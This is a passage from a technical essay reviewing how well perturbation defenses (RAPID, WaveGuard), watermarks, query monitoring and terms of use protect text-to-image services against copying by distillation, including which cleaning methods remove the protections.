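A reasonable reply is that a service can't take two minutes over every picture, so the original methods were never an option and the useful question is which loss works in a decoder. RAPID answers that question well. A provider would most want to see RAPID compared with one-pass networks such as AdvWM and WaveGuard, which are fast enough for a live service. Nobody has published such a test, with equal fidelity and the same substitute. There is also no control that uses random noise or a slight random tint as strong as RAPID's changes. Either might also hurt a model that trains on only 500 pictures, and measuring that damage would show how much of RAPID's effect depends on its loss.

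### Would the effect grow with scale?

Wang and colleagues suggest that RAPID would do even more damage in "large-scale industrial model distillation". Their evidence is that substitutes generally got worse with more training epochs, until about the seventh. The text treats these as epochs of decoder training and a caption calls them epochs of distillation, but either way the extra epochs added no new pictures. More passes over the same 500 pictures can make a model overfit, and two passes over clean ones had already lowered its QAlign score by up to 1.7 points. A large copying project instead shows the model many different pictures a few times each. ShareGPT-4o-Image had 90 times as many text-to-image pairs as RAPID's substitutes trained on. WaveGuard's tests are smaller still, and the only training-set size Gao and colleagues give for a substitute is ten pictures per painter.

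There is a stronger argument than the paper's that RAPID's protection persists as the training set grows. The perturbations all come from one change to one decoder, and a decoder trained on animal images also makes landscape images less useful for training. This suggests that the perturbations share a pattern, which would not average out and which a model would learn more precisely from more examples.

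Even if the damage persists as the training set grows, it should have a limit. A substitute that learned its training set perfectly would produce latents like those of the protected images, and its decoder would turn them into the pictures one gets by passing protected images through its VAE. Wang and colleagues measured such reconstructions for portraits at about 28 decibels from the clean version, with a clear color shift but the same face and composition. More data should not make the substitute worse than that.

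Nobody has published a QAlign score for those reconstructions, although computing it needs no training and would take an afternoon. If they score about 1.9, like the substitutes trained on PixArt's protected portraits, the damage should last however many images a copier collects. If they score 3.5, most of the damage comes from training badly on a small set, and collecting more images should repair much of it.

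### An experiment with a copy worth preventing

A decisive test would first show that copying works without protection. Hönig and colleagues did this before they tested any protection, using human judges to confirm that their fine-tuning could imitate unprotected art. For a text-to-image service, an open model can stand in for the provider, so producing the pictures takes only computing time. The open model should be clearly better than the substitute's starting checkpoint at something measurable, such as handling prompts with many objects or rendering legible text. A substitute trained on unprotected pictures has to gain a good part of that ability before it makes sense to train the same checkpoint on protected pictures and measure how much of the gain disappears, on a scale like the one Kang and colleagues use.

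The collection should grow in steps, say from 500 pictures to 5,000 and 50,000, because the trend matters more than the result at any one size. At least one substitute should have an encoder that the defender never used as a surrogate, and at least one run should train all the weights. Each condition also needs several runs. Kang and colleagues found that CSD protection scores typically differed by 0.15 between fine-tuning runs, on a scale where 1 is full protection.

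People would have to judge both the substitute's pictures and the released ones. For the substitute's pictures, the questions could follow Hönig and colleagues, who asked separately which picture looked better and which was closer to the artist's style, because a defense can spoil one without the other. For the released pictures, customers could rate a mix of protected and clean ones, without being told which is which, before and after an ordinary edit.

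## What happens when the attacker cleans, mixes or trains around protected images

So far, the substitute has trained on pictures as the service sent them. A copier who suspects a defense can process the pictures first, mix them with clean ones, train in a way that tolerates perturbations, or start from a model that the perturbation wasn't tailored to. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues ran eight tests between them of processed pictures or adapted training. In six, the countermeasure removed about half or more of the protective effect, although nobody had designed it to defeat WaveGuard or RAPID.

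### Cleaning the pictures before training

For any score $m$, the share of the protective effect that a countermeasure removes is

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{countered}} - m_{\text{protected}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{protected}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the countermeasure changes nothing, and 1 means the substitute does as well as one trained on clean pictures. For WaveGuard, the main score below is CSD, which was 0.613 with protection and 0.859 without. The second is ArtFID. For RAPID, the scores are QAlign (1.59 with protection, 3.10 without) and FID. The RAPID results use PixArt as the service and animal faces as the subject.

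| Defense | Countermeasure | Main score | Share removed | Share removed, second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard | Blur | 0.688 | 30% | 41% |
| WaveGuard | JPEG compression | 0.760 | 60% | 64% |
| WaveGuard | Diffusion purification | 0.825 | 86% | 78% |
| RAPID | Center crop | 1.87 | 19% | 24% |
| RAPID | Robust training | 2.31 | 48% | 91% |
| RAPID | VAE purification | 2.39 | 53% | 51% |
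| RAPID | JPEG compression | 2.59 | 66% | 66% |
| RAPID | Random noise | 2.74 | 76% | 34% |

The exact order of the RAPID rows isn't reliable, because QAlign may vary by half a point between training runs, but the overall result is clearer. Cropping did little to weaken RAPID's effect, so the perturbation doesn't depend on its exact position in the frame. JPEG compression removed about two thirds of the effect on both scores. Since JPEG mostly discards fine detail, this suggests that much of the perturbation is fine detail.

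Most surprisingly, a substitute trained on protected images with added random noise scored much better than one trained on protected images without added noise. Its PickScore and aesthetic score were within 0.05 of those of a substitute trained on clean images, even though the noise left the pictures visibly grainy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 color levels, which is about five times the typical change RAPID makes. RAPID's perturbation is harmful because of its precise pattern, and strong random noise apparently disrupts the encoder's response to that pattern.

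Both papers probably understate how much of the protection these countermeasures remove. Blur, compression and noise also make clean pictures worse training material, so each paper should have included a substitute trained on clean pictures processed the same way, but neither did. For example, if adding noise to the clean pictures would have lowered the clean score from 3.10 to 2.80, then the noise removed 95% of RAPID's effect, not 76%.

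Wang and colleagues tested JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75, which is common for pictures on the web. A service that delivers its pictures as JPEG files at that setting could therefore remove most of the protection itself, even if nobody attacks. To avoid this, it would have to send larger lossless files or train the decoder to withstand compression. WaveGuard's training already includes JPEG compression, but this hardly helped.

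Diffusion purification was the most effective countermeasure against WaveGuard. It adds enough noise to a picture to hide the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. Wang and colleagues didn't test it against RAPID. Their VAE purification only encodes and decodes each picture once, using the VAE of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and perturbations can mislead this kind of latent network too.

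*Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) shows that the choice of cleaning model can decide whether protection survives. Xue and Chen protected pictures with AdvDM at a budget of 16/255, then compared a generator's edits of them with and without cleaning. The edits had an FID of 166 for unprotected pictures and 297 for protected ones. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model left the score at 300, because the perturbation disrupted the cleaner's encoder. Cleaning with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels lowered it to 161, slightly better than the score for unprotected pictures. Without a test of a pixel-space purifier on RAPID's pictures, the 53% for VAE purification is a poor guide to what a determined copier could remove.

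The cost of cleaning is unlikely to stop an attacker. If cleaning takes a full minute of GPU time per picture and a GPU rents for $1 an hour, it adds less than 2 cents to a picture that may have cost 26 cents to collect. Cleaning 180,000 pictures would cost about $3,000.

Cleaning an image replaces some of its fine detail with the purifier's estimate, so the substitute partly learns from the purifier instead of the service. A copier who wants the service's photographic finish may lose some of it, while one who wants better prompt following loses little because the objects and their positions survive.

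### Training that expects a perturbation

In robust training, the attacker keeps the collected images as they are and trains the substitute model on perturbed copies. Before each update, the attacker's program computes a new perturbation that maximizes the substitute's denoising error, much as AdvDM does, and adds it to the copy. A model trained on many adversarial versions of each image should depend less on any particular version.

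In Wang and colleagues' test, this brought the substitute's FID to 66.47, compared with 60.13 after clean training and 132.62 after ordinary training on protected pictures. The six-point gap from clean training is within the noise in these experiments, so FID showed no measurable protection remaining. QAlign recovered only to 2.31. The two results are compatible because FID compares the contents of two collections, while QAlign rates how good each picture looks. The substitute may have returned to generating convincing animals, but with rougher image quality.

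Robust training may itself cause some of that roughness. A substitute trained robustly on clean pictures would show how much, but the paper doesn't include one. The method is also slower, since the test used five extra gradient steps per update. Even so, a project the size of Janus-4o, which took 48 GPU-hours, would need only a few hundred GPU-hours with this method.

### Mixing in clean pictures, or filtering out protected ones

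A real training set rarely comes from one source. Copiers can mix protected pictures with pictures they saved before the defense started, published collections, photographs and the output of other generators. Both papers varied the proportion of protected pictures.

| Protected share | WaveGuard, CSD | RAPID, QAlign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 3.10 |
| 20% | 0.816 | 2.54 |
| 40% | – | 2.47 |
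| 50% | 0.664 | – |
| 60% | – | 2.16 |
| 80% | – | 2.23 |
| All | 0.663 | 1.59 |

When one picture in five was protected, RAPID kept 37% of the effect it has when every picture is protected, and WaveGuard kept only 15%. With half the pictures protected, WaveGuard's CSD was almost the same as with all of them protected, but its effect on ArtFID was only 69% as large. The WaveGuard test used ten pictures per painter, so one in five means two pictures. RAPID's scores don't fall steadily either, and the difference between 60% and 80% protected is probably chance.

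The results may overstate how much protected pictures hurt a copier who mixes them with clean ones. A copier who already has clean pictures mainly needs to know whether adding protected ones helps or hurts. Testing this would mean training one substitute on the clean pictures alone and another on the same pictures plus the protected ones. Both papers instead compare each mixture with a set that has clean pictures in place of the protected ones. If training on only the eight clean pictures of a painter's style gave a CSD of 0.80, adding the two protected ones would have helped the copier slightly, but if it gave 0.84, adding them would have hurt.

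Wang and colleagues also tried to separate protected pictures from clean ones. They passed 500 of each through CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, and flagged the 500 whose features were furthest from typical. This worked about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.5085 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It caught 50.6% of the protected pictures. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.4994 on the clean pictures, which is impossible with 500 pictures and is probably a misprint for 0.494.

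This test was easy for the defense to pass because CLIP's features mainly describe what a picture shows, and a method that looks for rare outliers is unlikely to work when half of the pictures are protected. A classifier trained on known examples would be a harder test. But detection matters little in the setting RAPID is meant for, because the copier knows that every picture collected from the service after a certain date is protected.

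### Substitutes with a different encoder

In all of these tests, as in WaveGuard's on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the defender's surrogate was a good match for the attacker's substitute. Wang and colleagues expect RAPID to transfer poorly to a dissimilar VAE family, since each VAE smooths and reconstructs images differently, but they give no figures.

*Pretender*, a defense for personal photographs and artworks, illustrates how quickly protection can fade. Sun, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations for individual pictures against Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned four models on the protected pictures. The table shows the FID of the imitations, first with clean training pictures and then with protected ones. A larger rise means better protection.

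| Model the attacker fine-tunes | LoRA | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 59 → 93 | 58 → 156 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 52 → 118 | 47 → 127 |
| SDXL | 54 → 66 | 54 → 70 |
| SANA | 65 → 69 | 82 → 86 |

With DreamBooth, the rise shrank from 98 points to 80 on Stable Diffusion 2, 16 on SDXL and 4 on SANA. Protection therefore held up on Stable Diffusion 2 but mostly disappeared on SDXL and SANA, which use their own autoencoders. This is what we would expect if perturbations mainly exploit the encoder, although SDXL and SANA also differ in other ways that may explain some of the loss.

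There is little evidence on newer encoders. *UniDef*, a 2026 defense against AI editing, reports FID scores of 228 for models based on SDXL, 110 for Qwen and 170 for FLUX. It gives no scores for unprotected pictures or rival defenses on these models, so these results don't show how strong the protection was.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they tried with SSD-1B and FLUX.2 klein, is to train the decoder against several surrogates at once. The linear model of the shared decoder suggests what this costs. Let $A^{(k)}$ describe how surrogate $k$'s latents respond to the update $\Delta\theta$, and let $\rho$ be the largest update that keeps the pictures looking right. Then

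$$\max_{\|\Delta\theta\|\le\rho}\sum_k \|A^{(k)}\Delta\theta\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_k \max_{\|\Delta\theta\|\le\rho}\|A^{(k)}\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

The two sides are equal only if the same update is the best one for every surrogate. In the worst case, where two encoders are equally sensitive but respond to unrelated changes, the same visual budget produces on average half as much squared latent shift per encoder. If training adds up the terms, an update that disturbed only one encoder could score just as well as one that disturbed both. A provider would therefore need separate results for each encoder and a measure of how much protection against SSD-1B was given up to cover FLUX.2 klein, but the paper reports neither.

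### Raw pixels and image tokens

A copier can also avoid the latent encoder by training a pixel-space diffusion model, which adds noise to the picture itself and learns to remove it. In the training loss, the encoder $E_s$ then returns the picture unchanged, so the change that reaches the substitute, $\Delta$, equals the perturbation $\delta$.

RAPID and WaveGuard depend on an encoder that amplifies small changes to an image, and a pixel-space substitute has no such encoder. If $\delta$ is too faint for a customer to notice, the substitute learns from pictures that look right, and in principle the worst it can learn is to reproduce the same faint pattern.

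Xue and Chen's experiments fit this account, although they tested editing with fixed model weights rather than training. They computed perturbations that raise the denoising error, working directly on the pixels for models that operate on pixels, and compared the FID of the edited images.

| Model | Works on | No perturbation | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 179 | 226 |
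| DiT | Latents | 131 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 82 | 86 |

Even perturbations of 16/255, twice WaveGuard's limit, barely affected the pixel-space models. Xue and Chen offer two reasons. Pixel-space models lack the encoder that can amplify a perturbation as much as tenfold in latent models, and their denoisers have already learned to handle random noise far stronger than any protective perturbation.

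RAPID doesn't directly cover pixel-space models. For those, Wang and colleagues suggest data poisoning or "unlearnable examples", which are images altered so that a model trained on them learns little of use. Unlearnable examples work on classifiers through a label shortcut that isn't available against an image generator.

A copier can exploit this limitation by cleaning the pictures with a pixel-space model and then training an ordinary latent model as the substitute. The pixel-space model only has to be good enough to clean pictures, so the limitation matters even though few generators currently work on raw pixels and a copier wants a strong free checkpoint to start from.

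Autoregressive substitutes such as Janus-4o are harder to predict. Their encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector $e$ and replaces it with the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the nearest entry is $c_a$. A shift $\Delta$ in the vector makes another entry, $c_b$, nearer only if

$$\Delta\cdot(c_b-c_a) > \tfrac12\left(\|e-c_b\|^2-\|e-c_a\|^2\right).$$

Rounding to the codebook erases any shift below this threshold. A larger shift changes the token, and the resulting error can be larger than the shift itself. A perturbation could therefore have no effect on most patches but a large effect on those where two entries were almost equally close. How many patches fall into each group depends on the codebook. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested a token-based substitute, although one of the best-documented copies of GPT-4o is token-based. Checking would take little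 compute, since counting how many tokens change between a clean and a protected picture requires no training.

### The record of image protection for artists

Earlier tools for protecting artists, such as Glaze and Mist, did well in their developers' tests, then lost much of their effect once other people looked for ways around them. In a 2024 study, Hönig and colleagues found that a standard fine-tuning script already weakened Glaze, and that simple, widely available processing was enough to bypass the protections they studied. One of their methods, Noisy Upscaling, adds noise to a picture and then uses an upscaling model to restore it.

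LightShed (2025) is more specialized. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how its autoencoder learns to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct only the perturbation. If the reconstruction contains enough information, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the perturbation. It works on several kinds of protection, including Glaze and perturbations like Nightshade's, even when they are combined. This suggests that protective perturbations are similar enough to be learned.

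That is a concern for RAPID in particular, since all of its perturbations come from one change to one decoder. Their regularity should keep them from averaging out in a large training set, but it should also make them easier to recognize and subtract. However, a network like LightShed's needs examples of the perturbation to learn from. Anyone can produce such examples for Glaze by running the program on their own pictures, but a service's decoder is private. An attacker would have to build an imitation of the defense from the published method, and nobody has tested how well a remover trained on the imitation would work on the original.

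General-purpose models have since made specialized removal tools less necessary. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models and asked them in plain language to clean the pictures. They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes without adapting the models to any of them. In four of the studies, they also tested attacks built for that scheme, including Noisy Upscaling and LightShed, and the general models did better. Larger and newer models cleaned better, so the threat to existing protections should grow without further work by attackers.

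The same team tried twice to build protections that would survive its own attack by including the cleaning model when computing the perturbation. Both attempts failed. The most promising sign came from VINE, a watermark that puts its signal in the low frequencies of a picture, where cleaning does less damage. But cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed the watermark. RAPID withstands a much larger crop but loses most of its effect when the picture is compressed.

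Preparing for a known countermeasure sometimes helps. Sun and colleagues built a second version of Pretender that simulates JPEG compression and coarser color values while computing the perturbation. With DreamBooth, compression removed 77% of the original version's effect on FID but only 21% of the new version's. Upscaling, which the new version doesn't simulate, removed 67% of the original's effect and 70% of the new version's. An attacker can evidently still switch to a countermeasure that the defender hasn't prepared for.

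UniDef's robustness tests, like those of many newer defenses, don't include cleaned, unprotected pictures as a control. After a purification method called IMPRESS was applied, edits of pictures protected by UniDef had a PSNR of 18.87 relative to edits of the originals, compared with 19.22 for an earlier defense. Lower is better for the defense, so UniDef did slightly better, but without the control, the results don't show that either defense still had a useful effect.

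### Who has to move first

A broader objection applies whatever countermeasure the attacker uses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised it in 2021 about tools that alter personal photographs to defeat facial recognition. Once someone posts an altered photo, the alteration has to work against every model trained later, including models designed with that tool in mind. The attacker can keep the photo and wait for a model that defeats the alteration. Pleimling and colleagues make the same point, writing that "the defender has only one chance to protect the images".

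A provider is in a better position than a person with a photo online because it can replace its decoder at any time, which changes the perturbation in every picture it sends afterward. Old pictures also become less useful to a copier as the service improves, whereas a painter's style doesn't go out of date in the same way. A copier who has to wait two years for a good way to clean today's pictures may end up with a substitute for an outdated model.

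Changing the decoder works best against attacks that learn one defense's pattern, since a new decoder would force the attacker to start over. It does little against diffusion purification or general image editors, which don't need to know the pattern. Changing the decoder often could also weaken the protection. A perturbation does the most damage when it shifts many images in the same direction, and the shifts in images collected under several decoders may partly cancel out.

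The attacker also gets feedback that the provider lacks. An attacker can clean a small batch of images in several ways, see which works best and apply it to the rest. The provider never sees how well the substitute performs, so it has no signal that its decoder needs replacing.

### What it takes to call a defense broken

Whether these results count as breaking the defenses depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, which work on language models has specified in more detail. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies three things. The query budget $Q$ is the number of requests an attacker can make, the data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts available, and the interface profile $P$ describes what users can send and what comes back. The framework sets no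 limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, such as cleaning the data, because the provider can't prevent it.

Libon and colleagues tested the idea on antidistillation sampling, which makes a language model choose words that are worse for a student model to learn from. Its developers had asked 5,231 math questions once each and trained a student on the answers. At the stronger settings, the student did worse than before training. When Libon and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the same answers, the student did better than before training at every setting they studied. Doubling the number of requests recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. Where the interface let users fix the first word of the answer, doing so added about 5 percentage points.

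RAPID's threat model sets no limit on requests, but each of its main tests uses 500 prompts with one picture each. An image service's interface also determines the file format, the resolution, how many pictures a prompt returns and whether users can fix the random starting noise. If users can fix the noise, someone who repeats an old request after the provider installs a new decoder could get the same picture with and without the perturbation. Such pairs can be used to train a model to remove the perturbation.

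Libon and colleagues also recommend judging an attacker's effort against its next-best alternative. For an image service, that is the public checkpoint, either unmodified or trained on clean pictures from elsewhere. A defense has failed in practice if cleaned pictures give the attacker a better substitute than it could have had without them. RAPID's tests can't establish whether this happened, because even training on clean pictures left the substitute with a worse QAlign score than the public checkpoint. The shares in the first table measure how much of a gap closed, but don't show whether an attacker gained from closing it.

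A fair test would also let the attacker know how the defense works and combine countermeasures. Wang and colleagues come closest, since their attacker knows that the pictures may carry a harmful signal. But they tried purification and robust training separately, and the two together might remove more of the protection. A fair test also needs to apply each countermeasure to unprotected pictures as a control.

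Testing a defense against a naive attacker first is useful because a defense that fails this test will also fail against more capable attackers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) ran this test on nine defense settings for language models, using three benchmarks. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score. The exception was removing the reasoning from answers, which cut the student's score on math problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. The teacher and student came from the same model family, so other pairs might behave differently. RAPID and WaveGuard do better than most of these defenses against a naive attacker. But the one setting that clearly worked withheld information from the student instead of corrupting it, which an image service can't do because it has to deliver the picture.

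## What watermarks, query monitoring and terms of use can do instead

A provider can also try to recognize copies of its model, slow down people who collect its pictures, or forbid copying and act against violators. None of these measures makes a collected picture less useful for training. They also take effect at different times than perturbation does and burden honest customers differently.

| Measure | When it acts | What it does about copying | What honest customers bear |
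|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | As each picture leaves the service | Makes the picture worse training material | A small change to every picture |
| Watermark that survives training | Once the provider can sample a suspected copy | Supplies evidence | A small change to every picture |
| Query monitoring | During collection | Slows, degrades or blocks suspicious accounts | Worse service for anyone wrongly flagged |
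| Terms of use | After the provider discovers a breach | Gives grounds for a ban or a lawsuit | Limits on what they may do with pictures they paid for |

### Watermarks that survive training

An ordinary watermark, such as the hidden message that Stable Signature's fine-tuned decoder embeds, lets a provider recognize its own pictures. But a copier keeps the collected pictures private and publishes only the substitute model or its output. The watermark therefore helps only if it is what researchers call radioactive, meaning that it carries over into the pictures the substitute generates.

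Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, tested whether a watermark carries over to a model trained on marked pictures. They generated marked pictures with one model, trained another model on them, and ran the watermark detector on the new model's output. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked pictures, so a detection rate of 1% means the detector found no trace of the watermark.

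| Watermark | Generator marked | Generator trained | Detected in marked pictures | Detected in the trained model's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| PRC | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Pixel-space diffusion | 100% | 80% |
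| WIAR | Autoregressive (VAR) | The same VAR model | 94–97% | 36–38% |
| WIAR | Autoregressive (RAR) | The same RAR model | 90–94% | 29–36% |

PRC and Tree-Ring hide a pattern in the random noise that a model turns into a picture. None of the three watermarks for latent diffusion carried over to a model fine-tuned on marked pictures, even after 800 epochs on a single one. Tree-Ring did carry over to a pixel-space model, but that model worked at 32 by 32 pixels, far too small for a commercial substitute.

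Meintz and colleagues report that these three watermarks survive encoding into the latent space, and they attribute the later loss of the watermarks to the adding and removing of noise during training. For Stable Signature, this account fits poorly with its developers' finding that the matching autoencoder erases the watermark. In both accounts, the provider has no watermark left to detect.

WIAR is the team's own watermark for autoregressive generators. At each step, the tokens produced so far seed a random split of the codebook into a green and a red list, and the service makes green tokens slightly more likely. The detector turns a picture back into tokens, repeats the splits and counts the green ones. If the green list makes up a share $\gamma$ of the codebook and a picture has $T$ tokens, of which $k$ are green, the test statistic is

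$$z = \frac{k - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

A 256-by-256-pixel picture from VAR has 680 tokens. If half the codebook is green, an unmarked picture should have about 340 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 13, so a count of 393 would put $z$ above 4.

A detection rate of 36% per picture can be enough to identify a copy, because a provider can usually sample a suspected model many times. Out of 100 pictures, a marked copy should trigger the detector about 36 times and an unrelated model about once. A bigger limitation than the detection rate is that WIAR depends on how a model splits pictures into tokens. In the single-picture test, it didn't transfer between VAR and RAR, or from either of them to latent diffusion.

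### A mark that carries over to latent diffusion

Less than a year later, two of the same researchers were on a team that reported a watermark that does carry over between latent diffusion models. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, draw one noise pattern $A$, keep it secret, and mix it into the starting noise $\epsilon$ of every picture:

$$\epsilon' = \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon + \sqrt{\alpha}\,A.$$

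With $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the starting noises of any two pictures have a correlation of about one half. A small network then learns to detect the pattern's influence in the latents of finished pictures.

The team marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained other models on 5,000 of them. The detector, again set to a 1% false positive rate, flagged 52% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after LoRA training and 77% after full fine-tuning. For SANA it flagged 97%, which is striking because SANA has its own autoencoder and the perturbations in the *Pretender* tests had almost no effect on it. This may be because the starting noise influences a picture's composition, which any encoder has to preserve, while a perturbation consists of faint detail that each encoder treats differently.

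Kociszewski and colleagues set the detector's threshold on clean images but don't report results for a SANA model trained on *unmarked* pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Without that control, some of the 97% could reflect how the detector responds to SANA's pictures in general. The detector rarely flagged real photographs (0.24% in one collection and none in another), which makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

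SERUM has little effect on customers. It adds almost no computing time, and average FID worsened from 17.9 to 19.0, which the paper attributes to slightly less variety. Customers get a normal picture, but a different one from what the service would have made without SERUM.

SERUM can also give each customer a different mark, which could reveal which account supplied a leaked collection. With 135 patterns used in pairs, it could distinguish 9,045 users, and it identified the right one for 99.8% of unedited pictures. However, the training tests used only one mark, and a copier with many accounts would mix many marks in one training set. SERUM was also tested against several removal methods, but only on the marked pictures themselves, so it is unknown how much of the mark reaches a substitute trained on cleaned pictures.

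*HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a watermark that carries a short message, so it can give more than a yes-or-no answer. The watermark is added at the narrowest point of a diffusion model's U-Net, where the numbers describe what a picture shows more than its individual pixels. Every picture with the same message gets the same shift there. This moves the average of the whole collection, and a model trained on the collection learns the new average. The same reasoning favors protective perturbations with a shared direction.

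In one experiment, a face generator was fine-tuned with LoRA on 10,000 marked pictures. A detector then distinguished its output from the original generator's with 98.57% accuracy and recovered 95.07% of the bits of an 8-bit message. With a 32-bit message, the detector recovered 68.7% of the bits, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Unlike SERUM's, HMARK's evaluation includes a control generator trained on the same images without the mark. The detector wrongly flagged 6.07% of that generator's pictures, about twice the rate for the untouched generator. Training on somebody's pictures can therefore make a model look slightly more marked even when the pictures carry no mark. The gap between 6% and 100% is still wide enough to support an accusation.

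The larger doubt is whether HMARK works on text-to-image models. The generators in the test were small, produced only faces and worked in pixel space, where watermarks carry over more easily. Li and colleagues concede that latent diffusion may require additional training. The mark can also make a person look slightly older or change their makeup. A customer who ordered a portrait might mind these changes more than faint noise.

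### Recognizing a copy from its style

A provider that never watermarked its images might still recognize a distilled copy of its model by how similar the two models' images are. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave a distilled model and its possible teachers an empty prompt and the same starting noise, then picked the teacher whose image was closest to the distilled model's by LPIPS. Across ten public models and three candidate teachers, this method picked the right teacher 96% of the time on average.

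That is a much easier problem than the one a provider faces. The test requires the suspect model's weights, which a commercial rival wouldn't publish. The ten models tested were also distilled with access to the teacher's internals, so they probably resemble their teachers more closely than a substitute trained only on collected images would. A provider also has to determine whether a model is a copy at all. On that yes-or-no question, the best accuracy was 86% on 30 pairs, where always answering "no" would have scored 67%.

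Texture looks more promising at first. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open generators and trained classifiers to identify which one made each picture. A small network given only 38 texture measurements was right 99.76% of the time, while people choosing between just two generators were right 62.61% of the time. The texture method also identified four closed services, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2.1, with 98.33% accuracy, although that test had only 40 validation pictures per service.

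None of this shows that a substitute inherits the texture of the service it copied, because Peng and colleagues trained no generator on the pictures. One of their results is at least compatible with the idea: when they passed every picture through Stable Diffusion's VAE and retrained a larger classifier on the results, it still identified the source perfectly. Something specific to each generator therefore survives the encoding step that comes before a latent substitute's training. That does not guarantee that it survives the training, as Tree-Ring demonstrates.

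Another of their experiments shows how a false accusation could arise. They trained a classifier on pictures from three of the generators and tested it on pictures from the fourth, HiDream. It attributed 93% of them to FLUX.2. A separate classifier, trained on all four generators, gave real photographs an average probability of 89% of coming from FLUX.2. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will pick a generator even when none of them made the picture, so a close match in texture doesn't prove copying. A useful experiment would fine-tune one checkpoint separately on each service's pictures and check whether the classifier identifies the right service each time.

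### Watching the queries

Query monitoring can flag an attack while the attacker is still collecting outputs. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early example for classifiers, measures the distances between a client's successive queries and raises an alarm when they stop following a normal distribution. It detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false positives.

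PRADA detected earlier attacks because their queries were unusual. One attack started with a few natural images and repeatedly moved each by a fixed step toward or away from a class, doubling its collection every round. Ordinary customers don't do that. Later attacks such as Knockoff Nets simply send natural images, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable against them.

Someone copying a text-to-image service is even harder to detect from the content of their queries. The prompts behind ShareGPT-4o-Image include descriptions of ordinary scenes, and those in JourneyDB came from real customers. Wang and colleagues list behavioral signals that providers can monitor instead, such as volume, timing, near-duplicate requests and unusually wide coverage of possible prompts. They also list ways to evade this monitoring, which include slowing down, mixing in normal requests, borrowing public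 prompts and using many accounts.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes large-scale collection harder to detect. With 100 accounts over 30 days, collecting the 45,000 text-to-image pairs in ShareGPT-4o-Image would take 15 pictures per account per day, and collecting the 180,000 images in Echo-4o-Image would take 60. Plenty of designers presumably make that many, so no single account would look suspicious. The provider would have to link the accounts, for instance through payment details or network addresses.

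False alarms are the other difficulty, since copiers are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's million customers are copiers, and its detector flags 90% of the copiers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers. The provider can't reasonably ban all of them, so it needs either a far more precise detector or a milder response.

Anthropic, which sells access to language models, appears to have chosen a milder response. According to Wang and colleagues, when a detector for its Claude Fable 5 model flags a request as likely distillation, the service answers with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer flagged by mistake still gets an answer, but a worse one. Wang and colleagues object that this can make the service significantly worse for honest users. They name no other provider, of text or images, that does this.

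An image service could do something similar by sending flagged requests to an older generator. It could also apply a stronger perturbation only to the images it returns for those requests. WaveGuard's limit on pixel changes is a single adjustable number, so the service could use 4/255 for most customers and 12/255 for suspicious accounts. That would ease the conflict between fidelity and protection, but a copier with several accounts could compare the images each one receives.

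### Terms of use and the Midjourney ban

Wang and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI among the providers whose terms prohibit using their services or outputs to develop competing services or train competing models. Such terms are easy to write, and they probably deter large companies with a reputation to lose. They do little to stop someone who is anonymous or outside the relevant courts' jurisdiction.

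Terms of use bind the customer who accepts them, but someone who downloads a published collection of GPT-4o images may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

In March 2024, Midjourney banned all employees of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Midjourney said accounts linked to a Stability employee had tried to collect prompts and images in bulk, and that the automated traffic had caused an outage. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, denied ordering any such collection, said his team had not been scraping Midjourney, and promised to look into it.

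Midjourney said the traffic was heavy enough to disrupt its service. Someone copying the model by requesting 15 pictures a day from each account would not have caused an outage. The penalty was also mild, since a ban stops further collection through known accounts but doesn't recover pictures already saved.

### Is training on another model's outputs wrong?

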